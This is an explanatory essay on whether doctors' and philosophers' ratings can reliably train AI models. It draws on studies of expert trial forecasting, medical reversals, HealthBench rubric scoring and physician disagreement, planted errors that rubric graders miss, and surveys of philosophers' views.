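Giving half the patients a placebo may seem wrong if many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Research ethicists address this problem with the idea of equipoise, a state of genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, distinguished two versions. The first, theoretical equipoise, exists when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced. Almost anything can upset that balance, including a doctor's hunch or the first pair of results, so a trial that depended on it could hardly begin, let alone finish.

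Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians have no consensus about which treatment is better, or when a new treatment is about to divide them. An investigator may have a strong preference and still run the trial ethically, provided they recognise that competent colleagues prefer the alternative. Freedman also required the trial to be designed so that a successful result could be expected to settle the dispute. London (2020) likewise argues in *Equipoise* that no account can work if it places the uncertainty in one person's mind.

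Freedman gave a doctor's private preference no authority, however strong it was. He pointed out that physicians earn their licences by acquiring knowledge that the profession has validated, not by showing "a superior capacity for guessing". During clinical equipoise, a physician who prefers treatment B may turn out to be right, but has no evidence that would convince an open-minded colleague who prefers A. If that physician's ratings are used to train a model, and they rate an answer recommending B above one recommending A, the reward model learns their private preference.

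Freedman's argument is about ethics, though, and doesn't establish how accurate experts' guesses are. If those guesses were usually right, experts' ratings would be useful even before a trial.

### How well experts predict trials

Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University, and his colleagues tested this with 137 oncologists who specialised in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer. The oncologists forecast the chance of success for each of five randomised trials in their specialty that were under way and had not reported results. A trial succeeded if the new treatment did better on the main measure set in advance.

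The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability for trial $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it didn't, the score over $N$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can score 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time.

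The oncologists averaged 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% for every trial. They had a good idea of how often trials succeed, with an average forecast of 34% against an actual rate of 40%, but they could not tell which ones would. Averaging their forecasts improved their score only to 0.25. A simple algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19.

In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman warned against basing policy on this result before others had replicated it. He thought better incentives might have improved the forecasts, and mentioned an unpublished study in which oncologists had done surprisingly well. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) is probably the published version of that study. The paper covers 1,217 forecasts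 of 25 trials by 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half the specialists first practised on five completed trials and saw how accurate they had been. The practice made no detectable difference, but both groups beat the uninformed forecast.

The people who run a trial know the treatment better than anyone else, but they also have a stake in it. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators to forecast the outcomes of their own trials and later obtained results for 104 of them. On average, the investigators gave their trials a 59.6% chance of success, but 43.3% succeeded.

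The last column of the table below gives the probability that a randomly chosen successful trial received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Forecasters | Brier score (always saying 50% scores 0.25) | Telling successes from failures |
|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists, individually | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| The same oncologists, pooled | 0.25 | 0.43 |
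| 148 cancer specialists | 0.21–0.22 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Investigators, on their own trials | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The investigators could to some extent tell which treatments were more likely to succeed, but their optimism cancelled the benefit in the Brier score. If they had approved the claim "this treatment will succeed" whenever they put its chances above 50%, they would have been wrong in 44% of those approvals. Only about one in six of the investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues contacted replied, so the rest may be better or worse at forecasting.

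Neurologists also have a mixed record at best. *Wisdom of the expert crowd* (2020) covered three trials, and on the stroke trial their combined forecasts did worse than a noncommittal one. It seems that experts sometimes know something about how a trial will turn out, but not nearly enough for their forecasts to replace the trial.

Approving promising treatments is also risky because few succeed. Using figures published in 2014, Benjamin and colleagues put the typical chance of success for a single trial at 48.3%. New drugs normally have to pass several trials, and if a drug had to pass three in a row at those odds, its chance of passing all of them would be about 11%.

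A trial can also give the wrong answer. It may be too small to detect a real benefit, succeed by chance, or measure only a surrogate outcome. The forecasting studies therefore tested whether experts could predict trial results, which is not quite the same as knowing what works.

### Established treatments that turn out not to work

Raters can also be wrong about treatments that doctors already use. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, which are practices that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an older or lesser standard of care. They reviewed 3,017 trials, most of them published between 2003 and 2017, and found 396 reversals. That is 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested new practices, which by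 definition can't be reversed.

One of the reversals concerned tight elastic stockings for stroke patients. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs, although hardly anyone had tested them on people who had just had a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Skin problems and other adverse events affected 5% of the wearers and 1% of the others.

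A quarter may overstate the share of medicine that is useless, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt and leading journals favor surprising results. Later reviews of the evidence confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals, and most of the others had an inconclusive review or none. The rate was also lower in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

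Still, each of these practices had enough support for doctors to use it. A developer who built an answer key from the guidelines before the stroke trial would have marked the stockings as correct, and raters who followed the guidelines would have scored very well against that key.

### Treatments proposed by AI systems

Language models now propose treatments that nobody has tried. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes two of the best-known systems, which appeared in the journal *Nature* in May 2026. Both consist of several AI agents that suggest hypotheses, propose experiments and interpret the results.

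Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In the laboratory, some of its candidates inhibited leukaemia cells at doses that doctors could plausibly use. Google's evaluation of the ideas was partly automated, and the ideas scored higher when the system used more computation on them. These scores measure how good a hypothesis looks. The cell experiments provide stronger evidence, but they measure effects on cells in a dish as a surrogate for patient survival, and the researchers noted that the treatments still needed rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

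Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed using drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It also proposed KL001, an experimental compound that nobody had given to a human, according to FutureHouse (2025). FutureHouse tested Robin's ideas on human retinal cells.

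Some people who read about the ROCK inhibitors online called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, one of Robin's developers took this as a good sign, because it meant that people believed the idea. They may be right to believe it, but they were convinced by the mechanism, which doesn't establish that the drugs would save anyone's sight. In May 2026, Robin's developers still said that the treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Encainide and flecainide had much stronger support in 1985, since they had at least suppressed extra heartbeats in patients.

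A Stanford project published in September 2026 tried to avoid the wait for trial results. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, its agents used only information from before January 2025 and proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with a protein called B7-H3. In August 2025 a drug company adopted the same broad strategy, and its treatment later received a breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Stanford team called this independent validation.

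It does validate the agents' choice of what to try. But a breakthrough designation is meant to speed up a drug's development and is not a finding that the drug works. The agents and the company may also have agreed because they drew on the same literature.

The agents' analysis of some 50,000 past trials may prove more useful. Drugs aimed at genes that are active in few cell types and behave like an on-off switch were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. If 10% of broadly targeted drugs succeed, about 15% of these narrowly targeted ones would. That difference would be valuable to a company choosing among candidates, but a rater who approved every narrowly targeted drug would still be wrong most of the time.

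The models behind Co-Scientist and Robin are already old, and better ones may well propose better candidates. But better models don't make patients respond to a treatment any sooner.

### Rewarding uncertainty instead of a verdict

Raters could reward answers that describe the uncertainty correctly, without having to decide whether a treatment works. In 1985 they could have preferred an answer saying that the drugs suppress extra beats but that no adequate trial had shown them to prevent deaths. A cardiologist could have checked this against the literature. Such ratings rely on what physicians know about the evidence. Raters would have penalised the confident recommendation for claiming more than the evidence showed. Developers should probably use this kind of rating wherever they can.

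They are harder to use when the answer gives a probability, as a patient deciding whether to join a trial might reasonably want. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and nobody can check this from one answer. With enough results the Brier score does the job. Suppose that treatments of a certain kind succeed with frequency $q$ and a model says $p$. Its expected score is

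$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model, so the model does best by giving $p = q$, the true frequency. But the rater doesn't know $q$ before the trial results are in, and has to use an estimate, $m$. By the same algebra, the model then gets the best rating by giving $p = m$. Training would teach it to repeat the rater's probability, whether or not that probability was accurate. A cardiologist in 1985 who was 80% sure that the drugs saved lives would have rated an answer of 80% above one of 30%.

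Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A model that gave every trial in the investigators' study a 43.3% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would have been 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. Its forecasts would not have helped a patient choose between treatments. A useful forecast has to distinguish promising treatments from unpromising ones, and only trial results can show whether it does.

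Some evidence suggests that models could provide such forecasts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models predicted the outcomes of experiments better than neuroscientists did. Both the models and the neuroscientists were more often right when they were more confident, unlike the social scientists described earlier. The experiments were laboratory studies, not trials of treatments, but developers could test models' forecasts of trials in the same way once the results came in.

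Until then, a rater can reward doubt only where they can see a reason for it. They can do this for a new drug, because everyone knows it is new. But an answer expressing doubt about stockings for stroke patients would have contradicted the national guidelines, so a conscientious rater would probably have marked it down.

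## Why agreement between doctors does not show that an answer is correct

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a new prescription usually has to judge the reply alone. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well people without medical training do this. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four practising physicians then rated whether each answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe". By that standard, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and the rest were low accuracy.

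In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who or what had written them. The answers came from a pool of 90, with 30 of each kind:

| Answer written by | Readers called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

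The low-accuracy answers did slightly better than the doctors' on all three measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Readers barely distinguished accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. Given equal numbers of each, someone who approves 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones will match the physicians' verdicts only 54% of the time. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

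GPT-3 is a very old model, and the readers were only imagining themselves as the patient. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* also notes that the doctors had volunteered their answers on a forum and may not have done their best work. That weakens the comparison between doctors and AI, but not the one between accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

People may be more careful when they know an AI wrote the advice. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 39.1% of 115 patients and relatives considered AI health information less trustworthy than traditional sources, and 6.1% considered it more trustworthy. But being suspicious of AI in general doesn't help them work out which answers are wrong.

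Shekar and colleagues labelled answers "low accuracy" based on the opinions of four physicians, but physicians' opinions depended on more than the text. Three of the four also rated answers from HealthTap doctors. They knew which answers came from the AI and rated those as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Some answers may therefore have been labelled "low accuracy" partly because the physicians knew where they came from.

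### Turning doctors' judgement into a score

An overall verdict lets a physician weigh tone, completeness and accuracy however they like. OpenAI tried to make the judgement more explicit with HealthBench, a benchmark released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria physicians wrote for marking the answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things the answer should not do.

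Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks how much the child weighs | 7 |
| Lists the warning signs that call for a doctor | 6 |
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | 4 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 |

A language model acts as the grader and marks each criterion as met or not met. If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

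$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 13 out of 17, or 76%. If it also recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, it scores 5 out of 17, or 29%.

OpenAI followed this in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians might give a model: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored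 43.7.

The physicians' score is strange if the rubrics measure correctness, since other physicians wrote them. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, found something similar with a Chinese benchmark that has 30 criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria, or 34%. These cases were hard, because the benchmark kept only those on which models did badly. Even so, the physicians probably scored low because they left out many things the rubric's author wanted to see, which they either thought unnecessary or didn't think of, and not because they were wrong about two thirds of the medicine. A model that writes longer and more thorough answers has an advantage on this kind of test, whether or not its advice is better.

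### How often doctors disagree, and about what

OpenAI also had physicians mark answers by hand to check the automatic grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion.

Physicians agreed with each other on 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who gave that share of "met" marks at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36. The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians roughly as well as they agree with each other. This makes it a decent substitute for a physician, but it doesn't show that either the grader or the physicians are right.

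Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the differences between marks come from. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the marks measures how far they spread around their average. Some of the spread arises because some physicians are more lenient than others, and some because some criteria are easier to meet than others. A variance decomposition estimates each of these parts and leaves whatever they don't account for as a residual:

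| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points in how often they marked criteria as met, while criteria typically differed by about 17 points in how often they were marked as met. Differences between lenient and strict doctors therefore account for only a small part of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria might not help much either, because the criterion explained just 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Medical specialty and answer length also predicted disagreement poorly.

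The 81.8% overstates how much the doctors disagree, because the residual also includes differences between answers, such as when two doctors agree that one answer lists the warning signs and another doesn't. The disagreement rate gives a rough correction. Two conflicting marks have a variance of 0.5 and two matching marks have none, so disagreement on 22.5% of cases contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, differences between doctors marking the same case still make up around 60% of the variance.

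The data can't show much about why the physicians disagreed. Exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements have no majority. No physician marked the same case twice, so a split could mean that two doctors hold different views or that one of them would have given a different mark on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with a borderline abnormality and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

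### Agreeing on how to answer an open question

For part of the data, Borgohain and Mariathas could test whether doctors disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain, because a separate group process had already sorted the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some questions were ambiguously worded or lacked information that the patient could have supplied. Others were complete but concerned something that medicine hasn't settled.

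| Kind of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they don't. The odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for questions with missing context, which is about 2.55 times the odds of 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, for questions without uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, but the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

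This is less surprising given that the physicians were marking how an answer handled uncertainty. In 1985, a cardiologist who believed in encainide and flecainide and one who doubted them could both have seen whether an answer admitted the lack of an adequate trial. They would have agreed on the mark even though they disagreed about whether the drugs worked and neither of them knew. Doctors also learn similar habits for dealing with doubt, such as describing the evidence honestly and referring the patient to a specialist, so they can often agree that an answer handled an open question well.

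Missing context is different because each physician has to supply the details themselves. If a parent writes that their child has a fever but doesn't give the child's age, one physician may picture a healthy ten-year-old and approve the advice to wait. Another may picture a newborn, for whom a fever is an emergency, and reject the same advice. Both could be right about the child they have in mind. Disagreement was highest (30.0%) in the part of HealthBench about asking for more context and lowest (19.2%) in the part about hedging, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

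A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing more complete questions. The gain might be small, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The contrast also depends on physicians recognising which questions medicine had not settled. Before the trial of elastic stockings for stroke patients, guidelines recommended the stockings, so a panel would probably have put a question about them under "no uncertainty". Doctors may disagree little in that category because they know the answer or because they share a mistake.

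### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Even when the correct answer is known, a rubric may not cover the part of the reply that is wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model inserted one error into an answer, without regard to the rubrics, and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missing safety advice. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the second model replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin". Each benchmark's usual grader then scored both versions of the answer.

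| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On HealthBench, the score fell after fewer than a third of the errors, and the true detection rate may be even lower. An error should rarely raise a score, so the 11.2% of scores that rose probably did so mostly because the grader was inconsistent. If the grader was equally likely to lower a score by mistake, only about 20% of the errors actually caused a drop. HealthBench Professional probably did worst because its rubrics are short, with about two criteria per question compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

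Many of these errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews they said that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Their opinions and the rubric scores came apart most clearly on numbers:

| Type of error | Reviews saying it could change diagnosis or treatment | HealthBench score fell |
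|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait who needs care | 100% | 72.8% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 15.8% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% |

There were only 18 reviews for each type, so the percentages in the middle column are rough. But the reviewers were unanimous about wrong doses, and the score still didn't fall four times out of five. The invented fever rubric above has the same weakness. No criterion mentions the amount, so an answer with ten times the right dose would still score 76%.

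The errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect. Farrow and colleagues also didn't check that the original answers were free of mistakes, though any existing mistake would normally appear in both versions. When either of two newer models replaced the grader, an unchanged score was still the most common outcome. The problem seems to lie mostly in what the criteria cover.

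Criteria about specific facts work better than general ones such as "is medically accurate", which leave the grader to rely on its own knowledge. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria about specific facts in a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. But a physician can only write a specific criterion for a mistake they expect. A criterion can state the right dose of paracetamol, but the answer may recommend a drug the physician never considered.

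Farrow and colleagues tried two ways around this. They first added a criterion for each of their 13 types of error. With the criterion for invented evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabrications but also often rejected real studies, especially those published after its training data ended. They then had a model split answers into separate claims and search for evidence on each. This method flagged the planted error in about 78% of the 380 pairs whose rubric scores had been tied. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were false.

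A high rubric score means that, as far as the grader can tell, an answer contains what certain doctors asked for and avoids the mistakes they named. The answer's other claims go unchecked, and the score can't show that the doctors' list was right. The rubrics in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) come from physicians' replies to real cases online. One model compares the advice in each reply with guidelines and published research and discards any case where they conflict. Another model then turns the remaining replies into criteria. The comparison is a sensible precaution, but it would miss a mistake in the guidelines themselves.

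## Philosophical and moral questions: no agreed standard of correctness

The trial of elastic stockings showed that the guidelines for stroke patients were wrong, but no trial could show whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Researchers can find out how much the pigs suffer and how many patients the resulting drug saves, but people who accept the same figures may still disagree about whether the experiments are acceptable.

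Raters also face this difficulty when users ask for personal advice, such as whether to report a colleague over their expenses or how much care they owe a difficult parent. A rater who prefers one piece of advice to another is partly choosing between views of what people owe each other.

### Three situations that look alike to a rater

A rater who reads an answer to a philosophical question often knows that thoughtful people disagree about the question and that there is nowhere to look up the answer. This could have several explanations, and what it means to call the rater "unreliable" depends on which one applies.

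A philosophical or moral question may have a correct answer even if there is no agreed way to find it. Either God exists or God doesn't, and as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?*, the truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. A rater who approves answers on the wrong side is unreliable in the ordinary sense, because their verdicts don't match the truth. But nobody can measure how often this happens. Raters were in a similar position with the heart drugs in 1985, except that they could expect a clinical trial.

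An answer may instead be correct only from a certain standpoint. The pig experiments are an example from *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) by Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, may accept the experiments if the benefits are large enough, while someone who thinks animals have rights may reject them whatever the benefits. If correctness depends on the standpoint, both could be right by their own standards. A rater is then unreliable if they judge by a different standard from the one the answer was supposed to meet, or if they misapply the right one, as a utilitarian would by approving the experiments without asking whether they would help anybody. Before anyone can measure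 a rater's accuracy here, the developer has to choose a standpoint, however expert the rater is.

Some questions may also have no correct answer. Carlsmith suggests that there may be no fact about whether self-replicating cellular automata, which are patterns on a grid that copy themselves according to simple rules, are alive. People developed the word "alive" for animals and plants, and its meaning may not settle this case. If so, a verdict of "alive" or "not alive" is neither correct nor incorrect. A rater can still be unreliable by answering arbitrarily, such as saying yes one day and no the next. They can also make a mistake by approving an answer that claims the matter is settled.

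Philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions fits morality. The best evidence on their views comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, in which Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. About 69% of those who answered the question on moral judgement accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false. About 21% favoured non-cognitivism, which holds that they express something more like an attitude. The 69% may include philosophers who don't think moral questions have one correct answer, because a cognitivist can believe that moral truths depend on a standpoint, or even that all moral beliefs are false.

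### The argument from disagreement

Some philosophers take a very dim view of what their subject has established. Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes Peter van Inwagen's claim that in metaphysics "there are no established facts to be learned", apart from facts about what people have thought. Van Inwagen adds that the rest of philosophy is no different. Applied to raters, the argument from disagreement runs as follows:

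1. Philosophers who know a question well hold positions on it that exclude each other.
2. At most one of these positions is correct.
3. The share of philosophers who are right therefore can't exceed the share who hold the most popular position.
4. Raters are no better at the question than philosophers are.
5. A rater approves an answer when they agree with its conclusion.
6. Raters' verdicts on such a question are therefore not reliable.

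The third step is arithmetic. If a share $p_i$ of philosophers hold position $i$, and position $c$ is the correct one, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = p_c \le \max_i p_i$$

If none of the positions is correct, average accuracy is zero. This generalizes the limit that disagreement places on two raters who answer yes or no.

Philosophers are fairly evenly divided over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if they expected you to take that box alone.

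"One-boxers" work out how much a person can expect to win, given each choice:

$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

"Two-boxers" reply that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. Your choice can't change that, so whatever is in there, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both.

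PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the following figures for this and two other questions. On moral motivation, internalists think that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motivation to avoid it, and externalists disagree.

| Question | More popular view | Less popular view | Other | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39.0% | One box, 31.2% | 30.8% | 1,071 |
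| Moral motivation | Internalism, 41.0% | Externalism, 39.3% | 25.3% | 1,429 |
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism, 69.3% | Non-cognitivism, 20.7% | 12.0% | 1,636 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because philosophers could choose more than one answer. On Newcomb's problem, at most 39% of those who answered can have the right view. Among those who chose a side, about 56% are right if two-boxing is correct and 44% if one-boxing is correct. Another 714 philosophers, 40% of the whole sample, skipped the question or didn't know it well enough to answer.

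The survey also asked about normative ethics, the general theory of what makes acts right or wrong. The main options were deontology (which starts from duties and rights), consequentialism (which looks only at consequences) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). None had majority support, so if exactly one is correct, most of the philosophers who answered did not favour it.

### How much the disagreement proves

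These figures make philosophers look more divided than they are. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem accept the same arithmetic and agree that the choice can't change what is in the box. They disagree about whether a rational person should go by what their choice would cause or by what it would be evidence of. A rater could therefore check most of an answer about the problem without taking a side. Similarly, a deontologist and a consequentialist will agree about most everyday advice, including that you shouldn't steal from a difficult parent.

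Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), observes that philosophers in the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking universities, agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, a new argument or a forceful objection, but much less on the big questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers have learned some answers. His examples include the falsity of logical positivism, a once-popular doctrine that statements which can't be verified are meaningless unless they are true by definition. A survey mostly about live disputes will tend to miss successes like this.

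The survey also combined people who accept a view with people who only lean towards it, which is a much more modest claim. Suppose everyone who took a side on Newcomb's problem was only 55% confident. Their average Brier score, the measure used for the forecasts of medical trials, would be 0.247 if two-boxing is right and 0.258 if one-boxing is. If they were all certain, it would be 0.444 or 0.556. The cautious philosophers do far better than the certain ones, but about the same as someone who says 50% to everything, who would score 0.25. Their caution makes their errors less serious, but their answers still give a rater little guidance.

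If correctness depends on a standpoint, more than one position can be correct. The utilitarian and the defender of animal rights may then both be right about the pigs, each by their own standard. The limit on average accuracy no longer applies, because it assumes that at most one position is correct.

Where the limit does apply, it is only an upper bound, because the most popular view could be wrong and the survey doesn't rule this out. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that philosophers' views might give some guidance about the truth if philosophy tended to converge on it. They think it is not clear that it does, so they don't claim that their results offer such guidance.

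Supervisors who rely on specialists still need a way to tell whether the specialists are right. Of the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one. They are much more accurate than other philosophers if two-boxing is correct, but less accurate if one-boxing is. Their agreement could come from a better understanding of the problem, but it could equally come from shared training, or from people who find two-boxing persuasive being more likely to go into decision theory. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which choice is right.

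The argument is therefore strongest for a verdict given without reasons on a question like Newcomb's problem, where the positions conflict and neither has general support. The argument's most doubtful premise is that raters approve only conclusions they share. Philosophy teachers regularly give good marks to essays they disagree with, and raters might be able to do the same.

### Do philosophers judge more steadily than other people?

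Even if nobody knows the right answer to a moral question, it shouldn't depend on the order in which somebody reads the examples. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order affected professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used hypothetical cases that bear on three well-known ideas:

- The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect.
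- The action–omission distinction treats doing harm as worse than allowing it.
- Moral luck concerns whether blame should depend on chance, for example when one of two equally careless drivers happens to kill a child.

The order of the cases affected all the groups' verdicts by a similar amount. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. They used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and a version of the "Asian disease" problem. In the original form of that problem,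 600 people are at risk and one option is certain to save 200 of them. People tend to like this option better when it is described as saving 200 people than when it is described as letting 400 die.

Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than academics in other fields. The delay didn't reduce the effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that the order effects also remained after allowing for familiarity with the cases and self-reported expertise, and that later research has confirmed the findings.

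These experiments measured only how consistent the verdicts were, but inconsistency limits how accurate they can be. In a made-up example, 70% of the philosophers who read a case first call the act acceptable, compared with 50% of those who read it second. If the order was assigned at random, about 20% or more of philosophers would have given a different verdict in the other order. As with two raters who disagree, one of each such person's two possible verdicts must be wrong, so average accuracy across the two orders can't be above 90%. Actual accuracy may be much lower, but this limit can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Comparing verdicts across orders can also detect arbitrary ratings on questions that may have no right answer.

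People with philosophical training seem to do better on some problems that have a known solution. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes research on 4,000 people in which those with such training did up to three times better on tests like the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a typical question from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must give the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. The training isn't necessarily the cause of the better scores, since careful people may be more likely to study philosophy. The ability to resist a tempting wrong answer also doesn't guarantee steady judgement on questions where no one can say which answer is wrong.

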